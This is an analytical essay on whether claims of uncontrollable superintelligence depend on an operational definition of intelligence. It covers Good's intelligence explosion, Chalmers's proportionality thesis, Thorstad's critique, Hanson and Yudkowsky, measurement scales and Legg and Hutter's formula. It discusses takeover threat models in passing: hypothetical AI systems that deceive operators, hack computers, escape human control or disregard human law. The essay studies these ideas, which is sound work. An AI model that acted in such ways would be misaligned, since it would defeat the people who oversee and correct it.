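# Do claims of uncontrollable superintelligence rest on an operational definition of intelligence?

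## The demand for a definition, a valid test and a link between them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, though authors differ on the details. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some researchers and AI companies now think something like this is likely and that people will lose control of the resulting system, meaning they will no longer be able to reliably stop, correct or direct it.

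Some critics reply that machine progress will run into physical or economic limits. Others object to the word "intelligence". They argue that anyone who predicts that a quantity will grow a thousandfold and then become dangerous should be able to say what the quantity is, how to measure it, and why a high value would be dangerous. Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century on the same problem in humans, and most of the tools for judging this objection come from psychology or physics.

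### The claim as a chain

The argument for an uncontrollable superintelligence usually has four steps:

1. People build machines with human-level intelligence.
2. Those machines help build better machines, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement).
3. The process speeds up until machines far surpass humans in intelligence (an intelligence explosion).
4. People cannot control machines that far surpass them.

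Intelligence appears in all four steps, but its role changes. Saying that a machine has reached human level requires a property that humans and machines share and a way to compare amounts of it. In the self-improvement step, intelligence is a cause, because more of it has to make a system better at designing AI systems, which is a rather specific skill. The phrase "far surpass" treats it as a quantity with a size. In the last step, it is a kind of power, such as the ability to deceive an operator or break into a computer.

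The argument works only if one property fills all these roles, or if someone shows that the different properties rise together. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example of how easily a person can have more of one property and less of another. Many of Alan Turing's contemporaries, he writes, were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems.

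AI researchers also lack an agreed definition of intelligence. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a collection of some 70 definitions and doubts that anyone will find a universal one. Nguyen thinks this ambiguity explains some well-known disagreements. One team judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that current systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks the team was looking at performance and LeCun at reasoning, though both called it intelligence.

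### Operational definitions

An operational definition specifies what to do or observe to decide whether, or how far, a thing has some property. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. Bridgman could not tell what pressure the apparatus had reached, and needed a new kind of gauge for each further record. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman drew the drastic conclusion that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

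Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a football pitch with a ruler or tape, the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light, and the distance to a star by long chains of inference. Bridgman thought that these are, strictly, different concepts, and that one word may cover two of them only where both methods apply and their results agree. He also warned that because the number line goes on forever, people wrongly assume that any property with a number attached does too. This warning applies to superintelligence, because anyone who extends a scale built on human beings far past the cleverest of them has the same problem Bridgman had with the broken gauges.

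Philosophers have largely rejected the strict doctrine. People mean far more by "length" than any procedure for measuring it, and Bridgman later admitted that the formula went too far when read out of context. Physicists also make good use of concepts that no instrument measures directly, such as the wavefunction. Bridgman had no objection to these, as long as the theory connected to measurement somewhere. Psychologists still use a milder kind of operational definition, which lists the observations a researcher will, for now, take as signs of a property. Edward Tolman, for example, used the time since a rat was last fed as the sign of hunger, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. It would be unreasonable to ask people who predict superintelligence for more than this kind of definition.

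The psychologist Edwin Boring gave the most famous operational definition of intelligence in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), four years before Bridgman's book: "Intelligence is what the tests test." The line is a concession, although out of context it sounds like a joke against psychology. Boring called the definition narrow, defended it only as a point of departure, and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

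Boring thought the tests measured something because adults' scores hardly change when they retake a test, different tests give roughly the same differences between people, and children keep about the same rank as they grow. But Boring thought the score reflected one factor common to many abilities, and that skill and knowledge were mostly separate from this factor. Some competent surgeons in the US Army had scored low. Boring compared tested intelligence to power and a special ability to the machine that uses the power, and thought it "folly to bet one's fortune on the power, forgetting the machine".

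Boring was even stricter about animals. He did not count a rat's success in a maze as a test of intelligence unless correlations established the connection. The same caution seems right for computers. People who do well on one set of puzzles tend to do well on another, but somebody has to check separately whether this holds for AI systems.

### Construct validity

Taken literally, Boring's definition equates intelligence with the test score, so no intelligence test could be wrong. Asking whether a test measures intelligence correctly makes sense only if "intelligence" means something beyond the testing procedure. That question concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test,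 as Cronbach and Meehl recount in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which is only the tendency of a test to give the same result when repeated. In a teaching example on the study site 1cademy, a researcher measures people's index fingers with a ruler and reports the lengths as levels of self-esteem. The measurements will agree from week to week, but they are not valid because finger length has nothing to do with self-esteem.

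AI testing has less absurd versions of the same fault. Researchers usually score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each for the demand a task makes on an ability or for another source of difficulty. One language model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four of the benchmarks, all supposedly tests of mathematical reasoning. The 59.1% was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPQA demands less reasoning than the benchmark on which the model scored 61.8%, but it also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge. A poor score on GPQA may therefore mean that a model cannot reason, or just that it does not know the science.

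A test has to be checked against something outside it. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Gökhan Akbay argues that IQ research never really had such a check. Alfred Binet, who devised the first IQ test, wanted scores to agree with outside judgments such as those of teachers. Later researchers relied on correlations among test scores and, in Akbay's account, refined definition and measurement against each other in a circle. Thermometry began no better, since the early thermoscope responded to both temperature and pressure. But a better understanding of heat led to better instruments, which in turn improved that understanding.

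Not everyone in the field would accept Akbay's harsh verdict. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the intelligence researcher Richard Haier (2014) calls intelligence testing one of the great successes of psychology, because scores predict so much about people's lives. The two views are compatible, since a test can predict well among humans even if its makers have no settled theory of what it measures. Such a test is good enough for placing schoolchildren, but it is a weak basis for extrapolating to things that are not human.

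Test theorists also no longer treat validity as a property of a test itself. *Reliability and Validity* (2018), a textbook chapter, applies the term to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A benchmark might therefore support the conclusion that a model can do a programmer's job without supporting the conclusion that nobody could switch the model off. The second conclusion requires a linking argument, which is the reasoning from a result on a test of intelligence to the predicted loss of control.

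### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Test results are numbers, so people are inclined to do arithmetic with them. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that the numerical results would lead people to mistake the intelligence test for a foot rule or a pair of scales. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, later explained which arithmetic suits each kind of measurement.

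An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which of them scratches which, with talc at 1, gypsum at 2, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. *Hard Headedness* (2014) compares these numbers with a second measure of hardness, which puts talc at 1, gypsum at 2, corundum at 400 and diamond at 1,500. One Mohs step therefore equals one unit on the second measure at the bottom of the scale and 1,100 units at the top, a difference that scratch tests can't show. Other methods do measure hardness on a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out, so the limit lies in the scratch test rather than in hardness.

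An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. On the Celsius scale, for example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds or ounces, because zero means no mass in all of these units.

IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Most modern tests have dropped this ratio. They place a person on a bell curve whose average the test makers set at 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, or occasionally 16 or 24, as *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* explains. If two people score 140 and 70 on a 15-point test, the same performances on a 24-point test would give scores of 164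 and 52, and the ratio between them would rise from two to more than three. "Twice as intelligent" therefore has no meaning on such a scale, because the ratio depends on which standard deviation the test makers chose.

Haier notes that an IQ score of 130 puts a person in the top 2% of the population. It does not mean they are 30% smarter than someone who scores 100. Because the score ranks people against each other, the scale also has a practical upper limit. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so there is nobody to compare such a score with.

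Specialists disagree over whether IQ has equal steps. Haier calls it an interval scale, but he also says that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136, which is hard to reconcile with that label. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* calls it ordinal "at best". Stevens described ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the division between the two types is too coarse. This disagreement hardly matters here, because none of these positions gives IQ a true zero.

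Some forecasts of superintelligence need a ratio scale of intelligence. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, count something as an intelligence explosion only if it reaches at least 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Haier wrote in 2014 that no such scale yet existed. Zhou and colleagues now offer 18 for AI systems, each with a zero. If these scales hold up, researchers could express growth as a multiple on any of them. But each model gets a separate level on each scale, so anyone claiming thousandfold growth in "intelligence" would still have to specify the scale.

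### The demand in its published form

Thorstad mostly criticizes forecasts of an intelligence explosion for their assumptions about growth, and is willing to grant for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept. He makes an exception when he discusses hardware growth. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

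Thorstad suspects that many readers will find this implausible, and argues that anyone who wants to make such claims must clarify the sense of "intelligence" in which it is meaningful to speak of an increase that large. They must also explain why more intelligence in that same sense should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI systems, and why a system with vastly more of it should have what Thorstad calls "godlike powers".

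A definition of intelligence settles little on its own, because it is hard to find one that supports both the measured increase and the link to loss of control. If intelligence means the number of transistors, the 33-million-fold increase is true, but nothing follows about control. If it means the ability to get one's way against human opposition, loss of control follows almost from the meaning of the words, but nobody has shown a 33-million-fold increase in that ability.

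Thorstad also asks for a test to go between the two. Defenders who think that existing performance measures track intelligence poorly "are welcome to supply alternative metrics" that show the growth they predict.

Thorstad allows that one might restate the argument without general intelligence, which would avoid at least the first half of the demand. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, argues from more mundane abilities such as hacking, making money and gaining social influence. Hacking is much easier to define and test than intelligence, but the argument then depends more on the link from these abilities to a catastrophe. Thorstad replies that Carlsmith would need a far more detailed argument for that link, because it is not enough to show that an AI system could manipulate people or cause a financial disaster.

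### Extraordinary claims

Critics often add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Haier credits this maxim to the astronomer Carl Sagan and uses it to challenge reports that training raises people's intelligence. Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning a low probability before considering the new evidence.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false multiplies those odds by 20. They become 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%. The claim is still probably false, even though the evidence was good. Even odds would require evidence 999 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

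With a prior of 1 in 10 instead, the same evidence gives a probability of 69%. So the maxim should persuade only someone who accepts the low prior. Thorstad argues for a low prior on the grounds that growth rarely keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude. Someone who sees machines that outdo humans as the ordinary continuation of present trends will not start at 1 in 1,000, and repeating the maxim will not change their mind. A 2% chance of disaster also does not obviously justify doing nothing, which is one reason people dispute whether the demand for definitions is fair.

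Estimating the factor of 20 also requires knowing what the claim predicts, because the factor is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. "Machines will become far more intelligent than us" might predict a higher examination score, a new theorem, a successful break-in or nothing in particular, depending on what the speaker means. If the meaning stays open, neither believers nor sceptics can say whether a new result supports the claim, or how strongly.

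Anyone who meets a particular version of the claim, whether in a philosopher's essay, a chart of benchmark scores or a bill before a legislature, can therefore ask three questions about it:

1. What does the author mean by intelligence, and what would one do or observe to find out how much of it a system has?
2. Does the proposed test measure that property, and on what kind of scale?
3. What reasoning leads from a result on the test to people losing control of the system?

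## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's restatement

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a few sentences by I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument is short enough to list:

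1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 leaves a gap, because a machine that designs better than humans might still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. Because it is a better designer than humans, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

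### Comparison and rate

To apply Good's definition, one would compare the machine with the best human at each intellectual activity. This requires deciding which does better at each one, but it doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

Good's definition also avoids the problem of how to rate machines that are good at some things and bad at others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, discusses one such machine in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. AI was by then superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic but subhuman at much else, so anyone who wanted to state Deep Blue's overall intelligence would first have to decide how much chess counts. An ultraintelligent machine outperforms humans at every intellectual task, so it ranks above them however the tasks are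 weighted.

This definition is fairly good by the standards of the field. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and everyone can agree that the prediction failed, because people still beat machines at most intellectual activities that year. The definition is not fully precise, since nobody has a complete list of intellectual activities and "far surpass" suggests a margin as well as a win. But one can read "far" as winning nearly every time, which requires only counting wins.

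Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine builds a successor that is better at designing machines but worse at proving theorems. If both still surpass every human at everything, Good's definition does not determine which is more intelligent. He writes of "even better machines" without specifying what they are better at.

The word "explosion" also implies a rate. Suppose there are five machines, each better than the one before at every intellectual activity. We could score them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or ½, ⅔, ⅘, 8/9 and 16/17, and each set of scores would put them in the right order. But intelligence explodes under the first set, rises steadily under the second, and approaches 1 without reaching it under the third. We cannot tell which description is right by comparing the machines' performance, because the comparisons give only an ordinal scale. To establish an explosion,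 we would need a scale on which the size of a step is meaningful and a measure of how long each step takes.

Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him. He called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out the proviso, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes it in an excerpt on the reading site Bookmate. So Good thought that a machine might be both ultraintelligent and docile, and he does not argue here that people will lose control. Anyone who uses his argument to predict loss of control has to add a reason why the machine would not be docile.

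### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something stops these systems from using their ability to create others. A war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build them might do so.

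Chalmers acknowledges that he needs a measure of intelligence, and assumes for the time being that one exists and gives every system a value. To avoid arguments about whether machines understand, he also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces. This is a step towards an operational definition, but it does not specify which outputs count or how to turn them into a number. The definition of AI++ also requires a measure that can compare the gap between a mouse and a genius with the gap between a genius and a machine, and it is hard to imagine one test that all three could take.

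The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggests that opponents would do best to attack it.

Chalmers also acknowledges the scoring problem, writing that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. I doubt our intuitions are precise enough to select such measures, because people often have a sense of who is cleverer than whom, but not of whether one machine is 10% cleverer than another.

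### Series that grow and series that stall

Suppose such a measure exists and the first machine scores 100. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next scores are 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. Intelligence grows tenfold after 25 generations, a hundredfold after 49 and a thousandfold after 73.

Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The scores are then 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they never reach 122. Even with infinitely many generations, each more intelligent than the last, none would be superintelligent.

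Whether the total is bounded depends on a simple rule. Add up the percentage gains. If the sum is finite, intelligence approaches a ceiling, and if the sum grows without limit, so does intelligence. But having a ceiling and staying near the human level are very different things, as other series show:

| How the gains change after the first 10% | Sum of the gains | What happens to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
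| They stay at 10% | Unlimited | No ceiling; 100 times the start after 49 generations |
| Each is half the one before | 20% | Ceiling at 1.21 times the start |
| Each is a tenth smaller than the one before | 100% | Ceiling at about 2.65 times the start |
| Each is a hundredth smaller than the one before | 1,000% | Ceiling at about 17,300 times the start |
| They run 10%, 10/2%, 10/3%, 10/4% and so on | Unlimited | No ceiling, but over 600 generations to double |

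Whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which nobody can know without measuring them. Diminishing returns alone don't rule one out. If each gain is a hundredth smaller than the one before, intelligence still grows a hundredfold, after 65 generations instead of 49. Growth without a ceiling can also be too slow to count as an explosion. The last series in the table has no ceiling, but it would take about six billion generations to grow tenfold.

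The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers correctly answered that his definitions rule this out, because each generation must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, δ. But this leaves open whether machines that satisfy the definition will keep appearing, which the proportionality thesis was supposed to show. Chalmers acknowledged that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

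Whether δ is a difference or a ratio also matters. If each generation adds 10 points to the original 100, a hundredfold increase takes 990 generations. Chalmers suggests making δ a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This simplifies the mathematics, but ratios only make sense on a scale with a true zero.

None of these series contains dates. If each generation takes two years to design the next, 49 generations take 98 years. Chalmers shortens this by supposing that each generation also runs on hardware twice as fast as the last, so the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on. These never total more than four years, however many generations there are, though he says physical limits would end the process at some point. Chalmers counts speed as separate from intelligence, so the suddenness in his account comes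 from increasing speed, which is much easier to measure than intelligence.

### Replacing intelligence with other capacities

Chalmers knew that many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a concept developed for humans applies to machines. So he restated the argument without it. The new version uses two capacities, G and H, and needs the following:

1. We can create systems with more G than we have.
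2. Among the systems that follow, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
3. A large enough amount of G brings any given amount of H, where H is some capacity we care about.

If the first system has δ times as much G as its human designers, the next can have at least δ² times as much as those designers, and the nth at least δⁿ times. H eventually increases too. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, and each generation has 10% more G than the last, H will have grown a hundredfold after 73 generations.

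In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. Chalmers suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. Other candidates for H include the capacity to do science, create weapons, take over the world or be happy. He says each needs its own argument, because capacities that occur together in humans need not occur together in machines.

He also weakens the conditions. The capacities need to go together only in some type of system that we can build, and G might bring the ability to create systems with H rather than H itself. For example, a brilliant designer might be good at designing happy systems without being happy. G also needs to grow only for as many generations as the conclusion requires.

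This deals with several objections. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield worried that AI would lack understanding, which she thinks is crucial to human intelligence. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers answered by replacing "intelligence" with "understanding" and running the argument again. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in what it measures would still be enormously significant.

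Chalmers was less accommodating to Selmer Bringsjord, who ranked systems by the class of problems they can compute in principle. Bringsjord argued that, on this definition, machines could never produce a successor of a higher class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, so the definition has little to do with what people ordinarily call intelligence. I think Chalmers is right, but his answer shows that definitions still matter to his restatement. A precise definition can make the argument fail, and Chalmers then needs some idea of what intelligence is to reject that definition.

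The formal version also defines a measure too loosely. Chalmers lets a set of numbers count as a measure of a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, and adds in brackets that one might require more. The argument does need more, because with order alone, anyone could label successive machines 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the labels alone would satisfy the proportionality condition.

### Thorstad on the Turing example

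Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Turing. Chalmers argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human led to Turing designing a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad has two objections.

One problem is that the example is a single case from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries or run into bottlenecks. Sceptics can grant that the proportionality thesis held then. They deny that it will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement. At 10% a generation, it would have to hold about 49 times in a row to produce a hundredfold increase.

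Thorstad's other objection, which underlies his remark about Turing's more intelligent contemporaries, is that the example confuses intelligence with design skill. Chalmers's substitution already answers this as a point of logic, because if G is design skill, it does not matter how clever Turing's contemporaries were. Thorstad accepts that Chalmers could make this change, but argues that the example then stops working. The machines Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything, so they are poor evidence that design skill produces more design skill. The gap between Turing and an average person was also not obviously small, since his inventions are a reason to think it was large.

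I find Thorstad convincing on both points, but they show only that Chalmers's evidence is thin. To argue that gains will shrink, Thorstad points to research in general, where good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

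The number of transistors on a chip still kept doubling throughout that period because the industry spent so much more on research. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would supply the extra research effort. Falling productivity makes the 10% series less likely, but we can't infer from it whether each gain would be half the previous one or only 1% smaller, a difference that would greatly change the outcome.

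### Betterness and superteachers

The economist Robin Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion in "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He imagined someone discovering a general theory of what makes things better and using it to improve anything, including themselves and the theory, so that betterness explodes. Nobody expects this to happen. Hanson wrote that theories of betterness "can exist, but are unlikely to add great power", and he thinks much the same of a comprehensive theory of intelligence.

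One commenter replied that betterness is an empty concept because no single mechanism makes a cup of tea, a car and a planet better. But the commenter argued that there might well be mechanisms behind all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that one could improve those.

A word deserves this defence if the things it covers tend to go together. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* uses the example of strength. "Strength" is a useful concept because arm strength and grip strength are related and both help people win fights. If none of that were true, the concept would be worthless. We can't judge somebody's car by the quality of their tea, so "betterness" fails this test. "Intelligence" passes for humans, whose scores on different mental tests correlate, but whether it passes for machines is a question for research.

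So Hanson's parody partly works against Good. Good did not need a single mechanism to define his first machine, because the definition only requires it to outperform people at every intellectual activity. But his argument then relies on "even better machines", and "better" is the vague word that Hanson mocks. If it means better at design, each machine may go on to design a better designer, but it doesn't follow that the machines will improve at other activities. If it means better at everything, Good needs a reason why all the abilities should rise together.

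The betterness parody is a much weaker objection to Chalmers's version with G and H, because that version is a conditional argument. Betterness does not meet its conditions, since nobody has shown that better things are proportionately better at making better things. The parody is still a fair objection to anyone who asserts that the conditions hold without saying what G is.

Chalmers's 2012 reply includes a parody that I think is more instructive, prompted by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. These include training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Unlike betterness, teaching is a real skill, and people try to measure it. But a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit how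 far the process could go. Chalmers replies that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. It may, but the parody shows that when a capacity seems to increase itself, someone still has to check that it does.

### Naming and measuring the capacity

With this substitution, critics can no longer dismiss the argument just because nobody has defined intelligence, since a programmer that builds better programmers is enough to start the argument. But the substitution replaces one vague question with several specific ones: what G and H are, what scale to measure them on, how much more G a system with 10% more G produces, and how much H comes with it. Chalmers's paper gives plausible candidates for the capacities but no measurements.

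An older example from Hanson suggests what one would measure. In 2008 he imagined UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another until it can take over most of the world's industries. The story opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his exchanges with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and built an early hypertext system in the 1960s, partly to build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson asks why a self-improving AI should do any better than Engelbart's team did.

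Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50% better. If the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25%. Engelbart's tools saved people time on typing and editing but didn't do their thinking. An AI that did most of the thinking in AI research would account for a larger share of performance, so improving it would help the research more.

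One can test this claim by estimating how much of the work of building the next system the current one does, and how much faster the work goes as a result. Researchers have recently begun to measure this. Some newer versions of the argument use terms of this kind from the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, is about AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. One can at least argue about "a century of progress" with reference to actual technologies, though it is not a precise unit.

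The H that matters for loss of control is something like the capacity to take over the world that Chalmers discusses. He says it is an open question which capacities would grow along with G. A system might also have the capacity to take over the world without using it. In his comment on the 2010 article, Hanson proposed handling conflicts with machines as people handle conflicts between generations, through law and contracts. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer much more powerful systems, and that such systems might have little incentive to respect human law. He added that both problems depend greatly on what the systems value.

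Hanson does not think the danger depends on intelligence either. In a 2012 comment on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that it hardly matters whether our descendants get their greater capacities from intelligence or from raw physical power. What matters to him is that they could have more capacity than we do and different values. A test of programming ability might give us some evidence of their capacity but not of their values.

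## Mathematical definitions of machine intelligence

Chalmers assumed that a measure of intelligence exists but did not supply one. Several researchers have proposed mathematical measures. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as average reward over all the problems a computer could generate. Eliezer Yudkowsky measures the power to hit small targets, and Samuel Alexander measures how far a machine can count past infinity. These are definitions of intelligence, if a formula counts as a definition, so critics are wrong to say that nobody has defined it. But the formulas imply different things about what self-improvement would do, and most are very hard to apply to a real machine.

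### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that gives the agent an observation and a reward after each action, where the reward is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. A game of chess, a job and an examination are all environments in this sense.

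They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.)
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses usually has high complexity.
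- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong.

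To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments. The first rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons. The second is a playground slide, where the agent earns a little for each turn it rests at the bottom, and climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down, which earns much more. The third is chess. A generalist agent learns simple patterns but plays chess badly, while a specialist plays perfect chess but is nearly useless in the other two environments. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real complexities would be far larger.

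| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.277. The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.053. So the generalist is about five times as intelligent by this measure. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

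Much of the generalist's lead comes from the weights. With equal weights, it would lead by only 1.5 to 1.2. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

### What the formula implies about growth

The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an agent Hutter had already defined. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can come arbitrarily close to its score.

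Because scores cannot exceed 1, predictions that a machine will reach a thousand times the human score must be wrong if humans score more than 0.001. Nobody knows what humans score, but Legg and Hutter suggest that it may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

Even the ratio between two scores depends on where the scale puts its zero, as it does with temperatures in Celsius. One can choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. Humans presumably do better than that, and the maximum score is 1, so nothing could be twice as intelligent as a human. If random behaviour is set to score 0, as in a later test, the possible ratio is much larger.

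A high score is also weak evidence of good performance in any one complicated environment. If describing our world took 1,000 bits, the world would contribute at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. If a machine became vastly better at achieving its goals on Earth but nowhere else, its score would barely change.

### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running however long one waits, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

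Legg and Hutter accept this, and say they have given a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, somebody could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather have a good definition and keep improving the tests. This is a sensible reply to Boring's kind of definition, although it leaves the testing still to do.

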